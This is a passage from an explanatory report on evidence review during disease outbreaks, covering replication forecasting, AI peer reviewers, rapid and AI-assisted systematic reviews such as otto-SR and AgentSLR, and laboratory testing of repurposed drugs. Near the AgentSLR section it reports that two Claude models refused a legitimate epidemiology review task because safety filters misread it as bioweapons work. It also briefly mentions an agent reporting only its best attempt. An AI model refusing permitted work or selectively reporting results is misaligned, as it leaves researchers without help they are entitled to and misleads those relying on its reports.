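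Later work did not fully settle this. *Emergence of a Bundibugyo virus variant in the 2026 outbreak*, which analysed 22 genomes, also suggested a new jump from an animal. *Clock-like behavior across Orthoebolavirus species suggests alternative evolution* found that the 2026 genomes did not fit the usual pattern of change over time, and left open the possibility that the virus had survived for years in someone infected earlier. The identification of the virus, on which the choice of tests and vaccines depended, did not change.

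Four of the five experts discussed the origin and agreed, but they were all interpreting the same three genomes, so their agreement was weaker evidence than it might have seemed. They read the family tree in the same way, which doesn't confirm that the tree is right.

### Predicting which findings will replicate

The virologists could compare a genome with known ones. Experts find it much harder to predict whether a surprising result would appear again in new data. In *Predicting the replicability of social and behavioural science claims in COVID-19 preprints*, Marcoci, Wilkinson and colleagues (2024) tested how well people could do this for 100 claims from preprints posted in the spring of 2020, on subjects such as conspiracy beliefs and social distancing.

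They recruited 98 experienced judges, mostly graduate students and researchers, and 88 beginners, who were undergraduates at one American university. Working in groups of four to six, the judges followed the same steps for each claim:

1. Each person read a summary, with a link to the preprint, and privately gave a lowest, highest and best estimate of the chance that the claim would replicate, with reasons.
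2. The group saw everyone's estimates and reasons without names, and discussed them online.
3. Each person privately gave a final estimate.

Meanwhile, other researchers tried to replicate as many of the claims as they could. They completed 35 replications, of which 29 were large enough to count. Sixteen of these used newly collected data and 13 used existing data from another source. A replication succeeded if it found a statistically significant effect in the same direction as the original, and 19 of the 29 did.

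| Way of predicting the 29 results | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| Experienced judges, after discussion | 61% |
| Always predict success | 66% |
| Beginners, after discussion | 69% |
| Betting market | 69% |
| Original *p*-value alone | 76% |

A *p*-value is the chance of getting a result at least as strong as the one observed if there were no real effect. The simple rule in the last row predicted success only if the original *p*-value was 0.001 or less. The betting market's starting prices were based on that rule, and they were slightly less accurate after people traded on their own opinions.

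Marcoci and colleagues describe both groups of judges as better than chance, meaning better than tossing a coin. Neither group clearly beat the harder standard of always predicting success. The differences in the table are also small. On 29 claims, 66% is 19 correct predictions and 76% is 22, so the *p*-value rule could have done better by luck. The rule would be less reliable for an AI-run analysis if the agent had reported only the best of many attempts.

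On average, the experienced judges gave the claims a 65% chance of replicating, almost exactly the share that did. But they were not good at predicting which claims would replicate. The overall success rate may not apply elsewhere, because researchers chose which claims to replicate. In *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences*, a larger study of papers from 2009 to 2018, 151 of 274 claims replicated (55%).

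Neither statistical knowledge nor experience of studying research made a judge reliably more accurate. After discussion, beginners changed their estimates more than experienced judges did, usually in the right direction, and became more confident. The experienced judges' accuracy fell from 64% to 61%.

These judges were experienced in assessing research but were not specialists in each subject, so specialists might have done better. Earlier results are mixed. Marcoci and colleagues cite four projects in which betting markets correctly predicted the outcomes of 73% of 103 replications. They also cite a test in which highly published cancer researchers predicted whether five mouse studies would replicate. None of the studies did, and the researchers were right only 30% of the time.

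Some of the replications may also have failed because conditions had changed since the original studies. If political views affected social distancing in April 2020 but not a year later, a replication could fail even though the original finding was correct.

An official with an hour of an expert's time therefore does better to ask what the evidence establishes and what would settle the remaining doubt than to ask whether the claim is true. If several experts are available, they should answer privately before talking to one another, so that the official can see how far they disagree. The full procedure is affordable, at about $200 per claim for the experienced judges, but not very quick, since they took three weeks to assess all 100 claims.

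The same project also shows a good use for fast review. Before each replication started, up to three specialists had five days to comment on its plan. A reviewer who finds a bad comparison group at that stage can still get it changed, which is impossible once the study has ended.

### How accurate AI reviewers are

The AI conference AAAI gave an AI review to all 22,977 papers submitted to the main track of its 2026 meeting. That figure comes from *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026), which reports the most detailed test of such reviews.

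Researchers took 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals, which publish their referees' reports, and had three AI models review the originally submitted versions. The models could read the supplementary files and code, search the web and raise up to five criticisms per paper. Then 45 scientists spent 469 hours rating 2,960 criticisms from the human and AI reviews.

| Reviewer | Criticisms that were correct | Criticisms that were correct, important and well supported |
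|---|---|---|
| Best human reviewer of each paper | 92% | 48% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86% | 60% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 84% | 53% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 82% | 50% |
| Worst human reviewer of each paper | 79% | 36% |

The AI reviewers' criticisms were wrong or unclear 14% to 18% of the time, about twice as often as the best human reviewer's. But their correct criticisms tended to be more important. The limit of five may have helped them by keeping out the minor remarks that lower the average of a long human review, though Kim and colleagues consider it a stricter test for AI. In total, the best human reviewers received about twice as many top ratings as GPT-5.2 (544 against 259).

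The ratings are uncertain. When two scientists rated the same criticism, they agreed 86% of the time on whether it was correct and 60% of the time on how important it was.

The most common complaint about the AI reviewers was that they did not know what was normal in a field. GPT-5.2 criticised a particle physics paper for not releasing enough detail for outsiders to reproduce the analysis, but the expert explained that CERN normally keeps such material internal. The AI reviewers also reported things as missing that were in the paper. Claude Opus 4.5 said that a study of air pollution had not corrected for a known bias, although the paper described the correction in seven lines, with an equation. An editor can check whether something is missing in a minute by searching the paper, but needs a specialist to recognise a demand that is unreasonable for the field.

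AI reviewers were better at tedious work. They found mistakes in statistics and read the submitted code. One expert admitted to not reading code regularly because it takes so long. AI reviewers are therefore particularly useful for checking an analysis that AI wrote and no person has read.

*How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (Litvak, 2026) measured what AI reviewers miss. Litvak planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers, by changing some passages and deleting others, and gave the papers to 11 AI systems or settings. The best, GPT-5.5, caught 71 errors, and the worst, a commercial tool called Reviewer3, caught 30. Together, the 11 caught 93.

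The seven errors that every system missed were all omissions. In one paper, for example, Litvak had deleted the details of the authors' advance plan and their statement that they had reported every measurement. A person can look for such gaps using a list of what a paper should contain, and the same list can be used for every paper of its kind.

Litvak did not measure false alarms. GPT-5.5 found 71 planted errors but made 512 comments, and nobody checked how many of its other comments were right. Some probably were, because the original papers also had faults. He also used AI to help create the errors and to decide which ones each system had caught, and checked only some of the results by hand.

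Google's Paper Assistant Tool divides a paper into sections, gives the harder ones more computing time and has AI agents check each in detail. It then merges their reports and uses web searches to catch references to papers or theorems that don't exist. *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool* (Jayaram, Tyler and colleagues, 2026) reports a test on 29 known errors in the equations and proofs of 26 mathematics and computer science papers. The tool found 26 of the errors (90%), while a single request to the same underlying model found 16 (55%).

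This test included no sound papers, so it could not show how often the tool would wrongly report a serious error. If few papers contain serious errors, even a fairly low rate of false alarms could produce more wrong warnings than right ones, as in the earlier drug screen example.

Google offered an earlier version of the tool to authors at two computer science conferences, and it reviewed more than 4,700 papers. Over 90% of the authors who responded to surveys found it mostly or very helpful, but only 56% at one conference and 65% at the other said its feedback was mostly or entirely factual. The tool sometimes misread files, relied on out-of-date information or declared a correct proof wrong. Jayaram and colleagues say they have dealt with the first two problems and are still working on the third.

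All these rates will soon be out of date, because AI companies have since released stronger models. But newer models are not always better reviewers. On a benchmark that Kim and colleagues built from their ratings, GPT-5.4 made few poor criticisms but raised only 27% of the good points that human reviewers had made, while the older GPT-5.2 raised 32%.

### Why several AI reviewers may add little

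Suppose two reviewers each catch half of the errors in a paper. If they miss errors independently, the chance that both miss any one error is 25%, so together they catch 75%. If they miss the same errors, together they catch only 50%.

Most cases lie in between, because some errors are hard for everyone. In the middle column below, half of the errors are easy and half are hard. Each reviewer has a 90% chance of catching an easy error and a 10% chance of catching a hard one, so each still catches 50% on average.

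| Reviewers | Caught if misses are independent | Caught if half the errors are hard for everyone | Caught if all miss the same errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 75% | 59% | 50% |
| 5 | 97% | 70% | 50% |
| 10 | 99.9% | 83% | 50% |

Kim and colleagues measured how much reviewers' criticisms overlap. They paired each criticism in one review with each criticism in another review of the same paper, and counted a pair as a match if both were the same objection to the same part of the paper. About 21% of the pairs from two AI reviewers matched, compared with 3% of the pairs from two people.

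That sevenfold gap is partly due to the length of the reviews. The AI reviews had about four criticisms each and the human ones about nine, and a shared criticism makes up a larger share of the possible pairs when the lists are short. Multiplying the match rate by the number of criticisms per review gives about 0.9 matches in another AI review for each AI criticism, and about 0.3 in another human review for each human criticism. On this rough measure, AI reviewers repeated one another about three times as often as people did.

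A single AI reviewer raised 27% of the points that a human reviewer had made, about as many as another person did. Three AI reviewers together raised 46%, compared with the 61% they would have raised if their gaps had been independent.

In Litvak's test, combining systems helped more, raising the number of errors caught from 71 to 93 out of 100. But if the 11 systems had missed errors independently, they would almost certainly have caught them all. Running the same model three times found nothing new, so the benefit came from using different models. Together, the 11 systems also made about 3,600 comments on ten papers, seven times as many as the best system alone. Many were probably duplicates, but somebody would still have to sort them.

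In the earlier example, specialists had 200 hours to check 100 urgent claims. The scientists in Kim and colleagues' study took roughly seven to ten minutes to rate each criticism. At that rate, specialists would spend 50 to 70 hours checking the criticisms from one AI reviewer. Checking those from three would take 150 to 200 hours, which is most or all of the time they have.

It makes more sense to start with one AI reviewer and add another from a different company only for the claims that matter most. A human reviewer adds more variety, but only if the review is their own. Two referees who secretly consult the same chatbot may give an editor little more than one opinion. Jayaram and colleagues cite an estimate by the AI-detection company Pangram that AI had written 21% of the reviews for a large machine-learning conference in 2026, against the conference's rules.

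### An economic model of review under AI

So far the number of specialists' hours has been fixed. Achim (2026), in *The Verification Bottleneck*, uses a mathematical model to examine how cheaper research might affect the time that reviewers are willing to give. The model has three kinds of actor:

- **Researchers** know how good their own work is and choose how broad to make each paper.
- **An editor** sees how broad a paper is but not how good it is, and decides how closely reviewers should examine it. The editor's aim is to establish as much knowledge as possible through review.
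- **Reviewers** volunteer more time if an average hour of reviewing establishes more knowledge.

Before AI, a broad and ambitious paper took a lot of work, and weaker researchers found it harder to benefit from one. The editor could therefore give such papers closer review and expect most of them to deserve it. A weaker researcher would not imitate a stronger one as long as

*v*(broad) − *v*(narrow) ≤ *c*(broad) − *c*(narrow),

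where *v* is the value that review would establish for the weaker researcher's paper and *c* is the cost of producing it. Suppose that closer review is worth three days' work to a weaker researcher, and that a broad paper takes five days longer to produce than a narrow one. Imitation does not pay. If AI reduces the extra work to one day, it does.

The editor can respond by demanding even broader papers, but these take longer to review. Alternatively, the editor can have strong and weak papers reviewed more alike, but then strong papers get too little scrutiny and weak ones too much. Either way, each hour of reviewing establishes less knowledge. Reviewers notice and volunteer fewer hours, which makes the loss larger.

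In the model, reviewers add time until the burden of another hour equals the average value of an hour of review, multiplied by how much they care about that value. Suppose this burden rises in proportion to the time they already give, and 1% more reviewing time establishes 0.5% more knowledge. If cheaper research then reduces the knowledge that a given amount of time can establish by 10%, reviewers spend about 7% less time, and the knowledge established falls by 13% in total.

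Achim's main result is that once research becomes cheap enough, making it cheaper still never increases the amount of verified knowledge or reviewing time, and may reduce both. The decline can stop if the editor stops trying to distinguish between researchers. Under some further conditions, the decline continues indefinitely. If the editor could see each paper's quality directly, cheaper research would never reduce either quantity.

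This problem arises because a paper's appearance becomes a worse guide to its quality, as Kusumegi and colleagues found for polished writing. It does not depend on a flood of papers, since the number of researchers in the model is fixed. A flood would be an additional problem.

Achim did not fit the model to data, so it does not show how close science is to the point where the decline begins. It also leaves out deadlines. There is some evidence for the assumption that reviewers respond to the importance of the work, since researchers agreed to review COVID-19 manuscripts for *JAMA Network Open* more often than other manuscripts. An emergency might therefore attract extra reviewers for a while, even if cheaper research discourages them in ordinary times. A fall in verified knowledge would not necessarily leave society worse off overall, because cheaper research also saves money and effort.

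The most doubtful assumption is that AI reduces the effort of producing papers but not of reviewing them. Achim relaxes it when discussing remedies, and finds that better checking tools would increase both verified knowledge and the time that reviewers offer. AI reviewers could have this effect if they save specialists more time than their false alarms take up.

Submission fees could also help, but only if broader papers cost more to submit. A flat fee might discourage some people from submitting at all, but it would not stop a weaker researcher from choosing the broader paper. In an emergency, a fee might also deter a small hospital with important data.

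Another remedy is to give the editor better information about quality before review begins. In the model, this works only if researchers cannot manipulate the information. Authors can manipulate an AI reviewer's report if they can run the same tool before submitting and fix whatever it finds. Jayaram and colleagues acknowledge that this could make weak papers look stronger and leave human reviewers with more work. A hospital's confirmation that it treated the patients, or an analysis plan registered before the study began, would be harder to manipulate.

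## Summarising many studies quickly

Referees judge one paper at a time, but officials often face dozens of studies that disagree. A systematic review brings these studies together, but *AgentSLR* (Padarha, Kearns and colleagues, 2026) cites averages of 67 weeks and $141,000 in labour per review. A rapid review drops or shortens some steps to finish in weeks or days, and AI systems can now do several of the steps in hours. Either approach may miss an important study without anybody noticing.

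### What a rapid review shortens

Suppose officials want to know whether statins reduce deaths from severe pneumonia.

| Step | Full systematic review | Common shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Fix the patients, treatments and outcomes in a public plan | Cover fewer treatments and outcomes |
| Search | Search several databases, trial registries and reference lists | Search one or two databases, in English only |
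| Screening | Two people separately read every abstract, then every full paper that remains | One person reads, and another checks some decisions |
| Extraction | Two people separately copy out each study's results | One person copies, and another checks |
| Risk of bias | Two people separately rate each study | One person rates, and another checks |
| Pooling | Combine the results statistically | Describe the results in words |
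| Grading | Rate how certain each combined result is | Rate only the main results |

In the simplest kind of pooling, the combined estimate is

Σ(*w* × estimate) / Σ*w*,

where each study's weight *w* is 1 divided by the square of its standard error, a measure of how far chance could have moved its estimate. A trial with four times as many patients usually has about half the standard error, so it gets about four times the weight.

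Many reviewers grade evidence using a system called GRADE. Evidence from randomised trials starts with a "high" rating. Reviewers lower it if, for example, the trials are at high risk of bias, have inconsistent results or include too few patients.

### How often the shortcuts change the answer

Narrowing the question is the safest shortcut, since it leaves some questions unanswered without making the other answers wrong. Limiting the search is riskier. In 2019 Marshall and colleagues simulated several shortcuts on 2,512 published reviews. Searching only PubMed changed the estimated effect at least slightly in 19% of them, and at least moderately in 10%.

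A changed estimate does not always change the conclusion. Nussbaumer-Streit and colleagues tested shorter searches on 60 reviews by Cochrane, an international organisation that reviews evidence on health care. When they combined one database with a second, or with a check of reference lists, only about 2% of the conclusions reversed. In another study of 59 Cochrane reviews, leaving out papers in languages other than English made little difference. But it may matter more in an epidemic that begins in China or the Congo, where doctors may publish the first reports in Chinese or French.

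The best evidence on screening is a 2020 randomised trial by Gartlehner and colleagues. One person reading abstracts missed 13% of the relevant studies, while two people missed 3%. If the two had missed studies independently, they would have missed only 1.7% (13% of 13%), so some abstracts must have been hard for everyone.

Buscemi and colleagues found in 2006 that having one person extract data and another check it took 36% less time than having two people extract it separately, but produced about 22% more errors. The combined results barely changed for most outcomes. A rapid review can therefore save time this way with little effect on its results, provided that someone rechecks the most important numbers, such as deaths.

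There is less evidence on shortcuts in the later steps, although the ivermectin reviews showed how much pooling weak trials can exaggerate a drug's benefit.

Wagner and colleagues surveyed 325 people who use reviews to make decisions or write guidelines. The median respondent would accept a 10% risk of a wrong answer in return for a faster review. That may be reasonable for a cheap measure that officials can easily reverse, but it is a high risk for a drug that could kill people.

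### Reviews during COVID-19

Cochrane's specialists in rapid reviews issued interim guidance in March 2020 and published a fuller version the following year. They recommended that two people screen at least a fifth of the abstracts together. One person would then screen the rest, and a second would read everything the first had excluded. This focuses the checking on wrongly excluded studies, which are the more serious mistake because reviewers will probably remove a wrongly included study at the next step but would not otherwise look again at an excluded one.

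Having a second person check only the abstracts that the first person excluded saves less time than it seems to. If the first person excludes 9,000 of 10,000 abstracts, the second still has to read those 9,000. Most of the time savings have to come from a narrower question, a shorter search and lighter checking at the later steps.

Many teams also reviewed the same questions. Siemens and colleagues found that three out of four published reviews of COVID-19 treatments had not been registered in advance, so other teams had no easy way to learn that someone had already started. Duplicated reviews waste reviewers' time and can mislead readers about how much evidence there is. If five reviews that agree about ivermectin all pooled the same trials, they are closer to one piece of evidence than to five.

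COVID-NMA, the living review that Oikonomidi and Davidson used to compare preprints with journal articles, avoided much of this waste. One international team published updated results every week, and anyone could use its data instead of starting again. The team had to recheck trials it had already included because preprints changed.

The WHO organised an even faster review of corticosteroids, cheap drugs that calm the immune system. Researchers running seven trials agreed on the analysis and shared their results before all of them had published. The pooled result appeared on September 2, 2020, the same day as the results of three of the trials. This worked because the trials were already running and the researchers knew one another. It would not have helped with trials that the organisers didn't know about.

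Reviews still need corrections after an emergency. The University of Cambridge reports that most reviews whose authors unknowingly cited retracted papers remain uncorrected a year after those authors are told. In a *Nature* comment, four researchers there warned that AI-generated fake papers would make this worse. They proposed a network of continually updated databases, each covering a broad subject, from which anyone could draw a very rapid review, according to The Living Library's *Will AI speed up literature reviews or derail them entirely?* A retracted trial could then be removed once from a database, instead of separately from 20 reviews.

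### AI at each step

The best-known AI system for reviews is otto-SR, which Cao and colleagues described in a June 2025 preprint. It uses language models to screen studies and extract their data. A later version of the preprint, *Automation of Systematic Reviews with Large Language Models*, compares it with graduate-level researchers on 32,357 records from five reviews and 4,495 pieces of data from seven.

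| Task | otto-SR | People |
|---|---|---|
| Eligible studies found | 96.7% | 81.7% |
| Ineligible studies rejected | 97.9% | 98.1% |
| Data extracted correctly | 93.1% | 79.7% |

On these figures, otto-SR would miss fewer than one of 20 eligible studies on average, and the researchers would miss almost four. But the researchers' result is surprisingly poor, since pairs of people missed only 3% of relevant studies in Gartlehner's trial, although it covered only abstracts. otto-SR might not miss fewer studies than the best human screeners, but it would still be much faster.

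It also rated risk of bias. Its agreement with the reference ratings, where 1 is perfect, was 0.98 for randomised trials and 0.74 for studies of diagnostic tests. Someone reviewing a new test should therefore check these ratings more closely than someone reviewing a drug.

The team then used otto-SR to repeat and update 12 Cochrane reviews in two days, which they estimated would have taken about 12 years of human labour. The system found 114 eligible studies, while the original reviewers had found 64, though some of the extra studies may have appeared after the original searches. With the new data, two reviews gained a statistically significant result and one lost it. Two people had checked every discrepancy first, so these results show what otto-SR can do with human help.

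Padarha and colleagues, who built a rival system, criticise otto-SR for relying on proprietary models. They also object that its developers used a language model to judge some of the results against reference answers the developers had corrected after running the system. The later version of the study partly addresses this, because the people who settled the reference answers for extraction and risk of bias were blinded. In a fully independent test, another team would settle the answers before anyone ran the system.

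*Why AI can't be trusted to write scientific reviews*, an opinion piece in *Nature* on Cochrane's own trials of AI tools, reports that the whole process has so far taken longer than doing a review by hand. Both the tools and the people using them needed long training first. This is consistent with the two-day figure, because otto-SR's developers already knew their system. A health ministry using such a tool for the first time during an outbreak would be in a position closer to Cochrane's.

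AI could also help search for studies, but it then has to select the right ones from the results. *The 52.7% Problem* (Pacheco-Torgal, 2026) describes MetaSyn, a test based on 442 published reviews and about 140,000 articles. The test includes decoys that look suitable but break one of the review's rules. The search could find up to 90.9% of the correct studies, but Pacheco-Torgal calls the systems "alarmingly unreliable" at choosing them.

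Ishikane and colleagues ran a randomised trial of AI-assisted data extraction from papers on mpox (*Efficacy of a Large Language Model Data Extraction System in Evidence Reviews*). Five experienced reviewers averaged 27.5 minutes per task with help from OpenAI's o3 model and 34.5 minutes without it. With only 20 completed tasks, this difference could have been due to chance.

The trial also reported perfect accuracy, but Challener and O'Horo (2026) point out that the task was too easy for this to show much about the model's ability. The model read only the first 10,000 characters of each paper and filled in items such as time and place, all of which a reader could find in the abstract. It extracted no results that a reviewer could pool, such as the number of deaths in each group.

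IT:U's *The science behind your doctor’s advice can take years* describes AutoForest, a tool for the later steps of a review. Reviewers upload their chosen studies, and the tool extracts the figures, helps to assess risk of bias and calculates the combined result. The calculation is the easiest part to check, because anyone with the extracted figures can repeat it in minutes. However, the tool cannot add relevant studies that the reviewers did not upload.

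The time saved by using AI can also shrink at the writing stage. In an exercise Leak-Smith reports in *AI-assisted vs human-only evidence review*, the AI-assisted version of a rapid review took 23% less time than the human one, but readers judged it less fluent and it needed more revisions.

### AgentSLR and nine dangerous diseases

AgentSLR is the most relevant of these systems to epidemics, because it summarises the facts officials need when an outbreak begins, such as the incubation period, the death rate and the size of past outbreaks. Padarha and colleagues used it on nine WHO priority viruses: Ebola, Marburg, Lassa, Zika, Nipah, MERS, the original SARS virus, Rift Valley fever and Crimean-Congo haemorrhagic fever. They compared its results with reviews by the Pathogen Epidemiology Review Group at Imperial College London, whose members have been reviewing the same diseases since 2019.

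The system searches three databases, screens abstracts and full papers, fills in a structured form for each paper and drafts a report. It took an average of 20 hours per disease, compared with an estimated 385 hours of human work. Padarha and colleagues describe the human time as about seven weeks, but that assumes eight hours a day with no weekends, and a five-day week would make it nearly ten. Neither figure includes the final statistical analysis and write-up. Computing cost about $50 to $137 per disease with their main model.

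The team could test screening on seven of the diseases.

| How papers were chosen | Eligible papers found | Chosen papers that were eligible |
|---|---|---|
| AI screened abstracts, then full papers | 81% | 75% |
| AI read every full paper | 89% | 68% |
| People screened abstracts, then AI screened full papers | 92% | 83% |

Skipping the abstract screening stage is impractical for people, who would have to read thousands of papers, but it added only about five hours to AgentSLR's screening time. The extra time looks worthwhile in an emergency, since people can remove unsuitable papers later but won't see relevant ones that were wrongly excluded by their abstracts.

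Limited access to papers caused a bigger gap. AgentSLR could obtain only 26% of the papers the experts had considered, because the rest were not freely available through its databases. If eligible papers were as likely to be free as the others, finding 81% of the free eligible papers would mean finding only about 21% of all eligible papers. When the team supplied 1,004 paywalled papers, the system screened them at least as well as the free ones. A university or ministry library could therefore fix much of this problem by arranging access in advance, without a better AI model.

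Extraction was harder than screening. The team tested extraction on four diseases, using papers the experts had already selected. The system correctly recognised 92% of the kinds of estimate in a paper, but it recorded only about 47% as many individual estimates as it should have. If the papers lost in screening contained as many estimates as the others, a complete run would capture at most about 38% of the estimates in the free papers (81% of 47%).

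Six epidemiologists also checked a sample of the system's entries. They judged 66% of the estimates relevant, and about 77% of the details in those were correct. They rated the system's overall competence at extracting estimates at 4.2 out of 7, where 4 meant a useful tool under human supervision, but rated it only 2.8 for extracting mathematical models of an epidemic. They still found that correcting the entries usually took less effort than starting from nothing.

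One of their complaints was that AgentSLR sometimes confused a paper's own findings with those it cited from earlier work. This matters particularly for pooling, because if ten papers quote the same estimate of Ebola's incubation period, a careless review could count one study ten times and report far too much certainty.

Its Ebola report may have a similar problem. It lists 1,104 outbreak records dating from 1967 to 2025, but there have been only a few dozen Ebola outbreaks, so many records must describe the same ones. The earliest date is also wrong, because scientists first identified Ebola in 1976. The system may have confused Ebola with Marburg virus, a close relative whose first known outbreak was in 1967. An epidemiologist could spot this quickly, but an official reading the report at the start of an outbreak might not.

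AgentSLR produced preliminary reviews for Rift Valley fever and Crimean-Congo haemorrhagic fever in under 48 hours. The Imperial group had not yet begun screening papers on either disease, so there was nothing to check these reviews against. This is usually the case in an emergency, when speed is most useful and accuracy least certain. Specialists could sensibly start from the AI's list of papers on the first day and verify each estimate before it goes into a forecast.

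The system's rules would also need changing for a new disease. They exclude case studies of fewer than ten infected people, which makes sense for Ebola but might discard the only early reports of an unknown virus.

Officials should also have a second AI model ready. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 refused the task, which Padarha and colleagues attribute to safety filters that treated epidemiological terms as a sign of work on bioweapons. Among the five models that ran, the cheapest scored about the same overall as GPT-5.2, which cost 96 times as much. Newer models may do better, but given these results, a team should test several before an outbreak.

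### Outbreak reports that are not yet studies

In the first days of an outbreak, most information comes from news stories and official notices. On August 28, 2026, the European Commission's Joint Research Centre reported exploratory research in which AI compiled this scattered information faster than people could by hand (*AI can improve disease surveillance in Europe, but human oversight remains essential*). The centre warned that human oversight was essential before anyone used these tools for real surveillance.

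In July the centre had published a longer report on its work, *The Digital Health Perspectives*. It describes using several language models together to turn notices from the WHO and the disease-reporting network ProMED into structured records, an approach the centre's researchers had set out earlier in *An Epidemiological Knowledge Graph* (2025). The report says that combining models makes the results more reliable, but warns that models produce made-up facts and are slow to incorporate new knowledge, a serious weakness when the disease is new.

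Duplicates need particular attention because a system can count the same cases twice. Suppose ProMED reports 40 cases on Monday and the WHO reports 55 on Thursday. The 55 probably include the 40, but a system that treats the notices as separate would report 95. Several models could all make this mistake, but a person can catch it by opening both notices and comparing the places, dates and case definitions.

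### When one trial holds half the evidence

Suppose there are 20 eligible trials among 10,000 records, and an AI system finds 95% of eligible trials. It will miss one on average. If each trial has the same independent chance of being missed, there is a 64% chance that the system misses at least one (1 − 0.95<sup>20</sup>).

Losing a small trial may hardly matter, but if one trial holds half of all the patients, there is a 5% chance of losing half the evidence. Even if that trial's result agrees with the others, losing it makes the uncertainty range about 41% wider, because the width of the range is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of patients.

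One trial, RECOVERY, supplied 1,007 of the 1,703 patients in the WHO's review of corticosteroids. Across all seven trials, 33% of patients given corticosteroids died, compared with 41% of the others. Without RECOVERY, the figures are 36% and 42%, and the difference could be due to chance. Adding up patients like this is cruder than proper pooling, but it shows how a review that missed RECOVERY could have left doctors unsure about a treatment that saved lives.

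Several human checks could reduce the risk. The figures below assume that the AI correctly rejects 97.9% of ineligible records, as otto-SR did, and so excludes about 9,770 records. They also assume that a person takes 30 seconds per abstract and misses 13% of eligible trials, independently of which ones the AI misses.

| Check | Time | Chance that the largest trial is still missing |
|---|---|---|
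| None | None | 5% |
| Read 300 excluded records at random | 2.5 hours | 4.9% |
| Read every excluded record | 81 hours | 0.7% |
| Look for the largest trials in trial registries | An hour or two | Very low, if the trial is registered |

A random sample is almost useless for this purpose. Even if all 300 sampled records were correctly excluded, the 3/*n* rule from the audit of an agent's report would only put the error rate below 1%, which would still allow for 98 missed trials, almost five times as many as exist.

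The best protection is for a person to search the registries for the disease and treatment, sort the trials by number of participants, and check that the review includes every large trial with results. This works because large trials are few and almost always registered. The search also reveals finished large trials whose results are unpublished, which screening papers cannot find. Asking two or three specialists to name the most important trials before they see the AI's list would help catch any that the registry search missed.

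This check does not protect against losing many small trials. If an AI system tends to miss a particular kind of study, such as those that report results only in a table, the review could be biased even if it includes every large trial. If there is time, a second person should also read the excluded records, starting with those the system excluded with the lowest confidence.

### What review authors now have to do

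On November 11, 2025, Cochrane and three other organisations that set standards for reviews published a joint *Position statement on artificial intelligence (AI) use in evidence synthesis* (2025). The other three were the Campbell Collaboration, which covers social policy, JBI, which covers health care, and the Collaboration for Environmental Evidence. The statement permits AI but makes authors responsible for the finished review, including the decision to use AI and any legal or ethical problems that follow. Authors also have to:

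- show that AI will not compromise the review's methods or integrity, as NYMC's *AI Use in Evidence Synthesis* summarises the rule
- keep people in oversight of what the AI does
- report their use of AI fully and openly.

Flemyng, Noel-Storr and colleagues, who wrote the statement, were concerned that companies develop many of the tools for profit, disclose little about their limits and have not tested them properly. They support RAISE, a longer set of recommendations that also covers the duties of developers, publishers and others.

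A later dispute shows how hard it can be to get disinterested evidence about a tool. In January 2025, a Cochrane journal invited the company Nested Knowledge to write about AutoLit, its AI tool for reviews. Six of its staff wrote the paper and disclosed their jobs and shares in the company. The journal published it in October and retracted it a few months later over conflicts of interest, according to Retraction Watch's *‘Disappointed’*. A review team considering AutoLit would need evidence from someone with no stake in the company, though the retraction does not show that the tool works badly.

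Showing that a tool is good enough may be the hardest requirement to meet in an emergency. To be reasonably sure that it misses fewer than 5% of eligible studies, a team would have to test it on about 60 studies already known to be eligible and find that it missed none, but a new disease may not have that many. The team could test the tool beforehand on a similar disease, such as SARS for a new coronavirus, and then have two people screen the first few hundred records of the real review to check whether the tool still finds the same studies they do.

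## Testing a predicted treatment in the laboratory and in patients

A review can only summarise existing studies. When a computer has just predicted that a drug will work against a new disease, there may be no studies of that use, and researchers have to test the prediction themselves. They usually start with cells in a dish, go on to animals and finish with a trial in patients. In 2020 AI could propose a treatment within days, but finding out whether it saved lives took months or years.

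### What each test can rule out

Software can produce a list of candidate treatments in several ways. Docking programs estimate how well a molecule would fit into a pocket on a protein, such as one the virus needs. Other systems search a knowledge graph, a database of links between drugs, proteins and diseases drawn largely from published papers. The times below are rough estimates for a drug that pharmacies already stock.

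| Test | What it rules out | What can still be wrong | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binding assay (mixing the drug with the protein) | Drugs that don't attach to their predicted target | The target may not matter to the disease | Days |
| Infected cells | Drugs that don't reduce the virus | The dose may be too high for a person, or the cells may be the wrong kind | Days to weeks |
| Infected animals | Drugs that don't reach the right organ at a safe dose | The animals may get the drug earlier than patients would | Weeks to months |
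| Randomised trial | Drugs that don't help patients | Rare side effects, or different results in other patients | Months to years |

The cell test needs a comparison with uninfected cells given the same dose of the drug. Dead cells make no virus, so without that comparison a drug that kills cells can look like an antiviral.

A newly invented molecule takes much longer to test than an existing drug, because chemists have to work out how to make it and healthy volunteers usually have to take it before patients do. Most predictions in an emergency therefore concern existing drugs.

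Computer predictions can improve the odds of finding a drug that works in cells. Gysi and colleagues (2021), in *Network medicine framework for identifying drug-repurposing opportunities for COVID-19*, ranked 6,340 drugs with several methods, including AI. When they tested top-ranked drugs in human cells, 62% reduced infection, compared with 0.8% in screens that used no predictions. This shows only that the ranking predicted what happens in cells.

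Success in animals doesn't guarantee success in patients either. Remdesivir, an antiviral given through a drip, protected monkeys from the Zaire type of Ebola even when researchers started treatment three days after infection. In PALM, a randomised trial in the Democratic Republic of the Congo in 2018 and 2019, 53% of the patients given remdesivir died, compared with about 35% of those given either of two antibody treatments. One possible reason is that patients often reach a clinic after several days of illness.

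### Drugs that worked only in the dish

Hydroxychloroquine blocked the coronavirus in monkey kidney cells, which laboratories use because viruses grow well in them. The virus enters those cells through acidic compartments that the drug disrupts, but it can enter lung cells using an enzyme on their surface instead. Two papers in *Nature* in July 2020 reported that chloroquine did not stop infection in human lung cells and that hydroxychloroquine did not help infected macaques. The lung-cell test takes days, but its result was published almost four months after the United States authorised hydroxychloroquine for emergency use.

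In *Drug-induced phospholipidosis confounds drug repurposing for SARS-CoV-2*, Tummino and colleagues (2021) report a more general problem. Some of them had earlier proposed drugs that attach to a human protein called the sigma receptor. These drugs stopped the virus in cells, but those that attached more tightly were not always better at stopping it, so the receptor probably did not explain the effect.

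Many of the active drugs had a greasy part and a positively charged part. Such molecules build up in the compartments where a cell breaks down waste, and fats called phospholipids then accumulate there. This condition, phospholipidosis, disturbs the membranes that the virus uses to copy itself.

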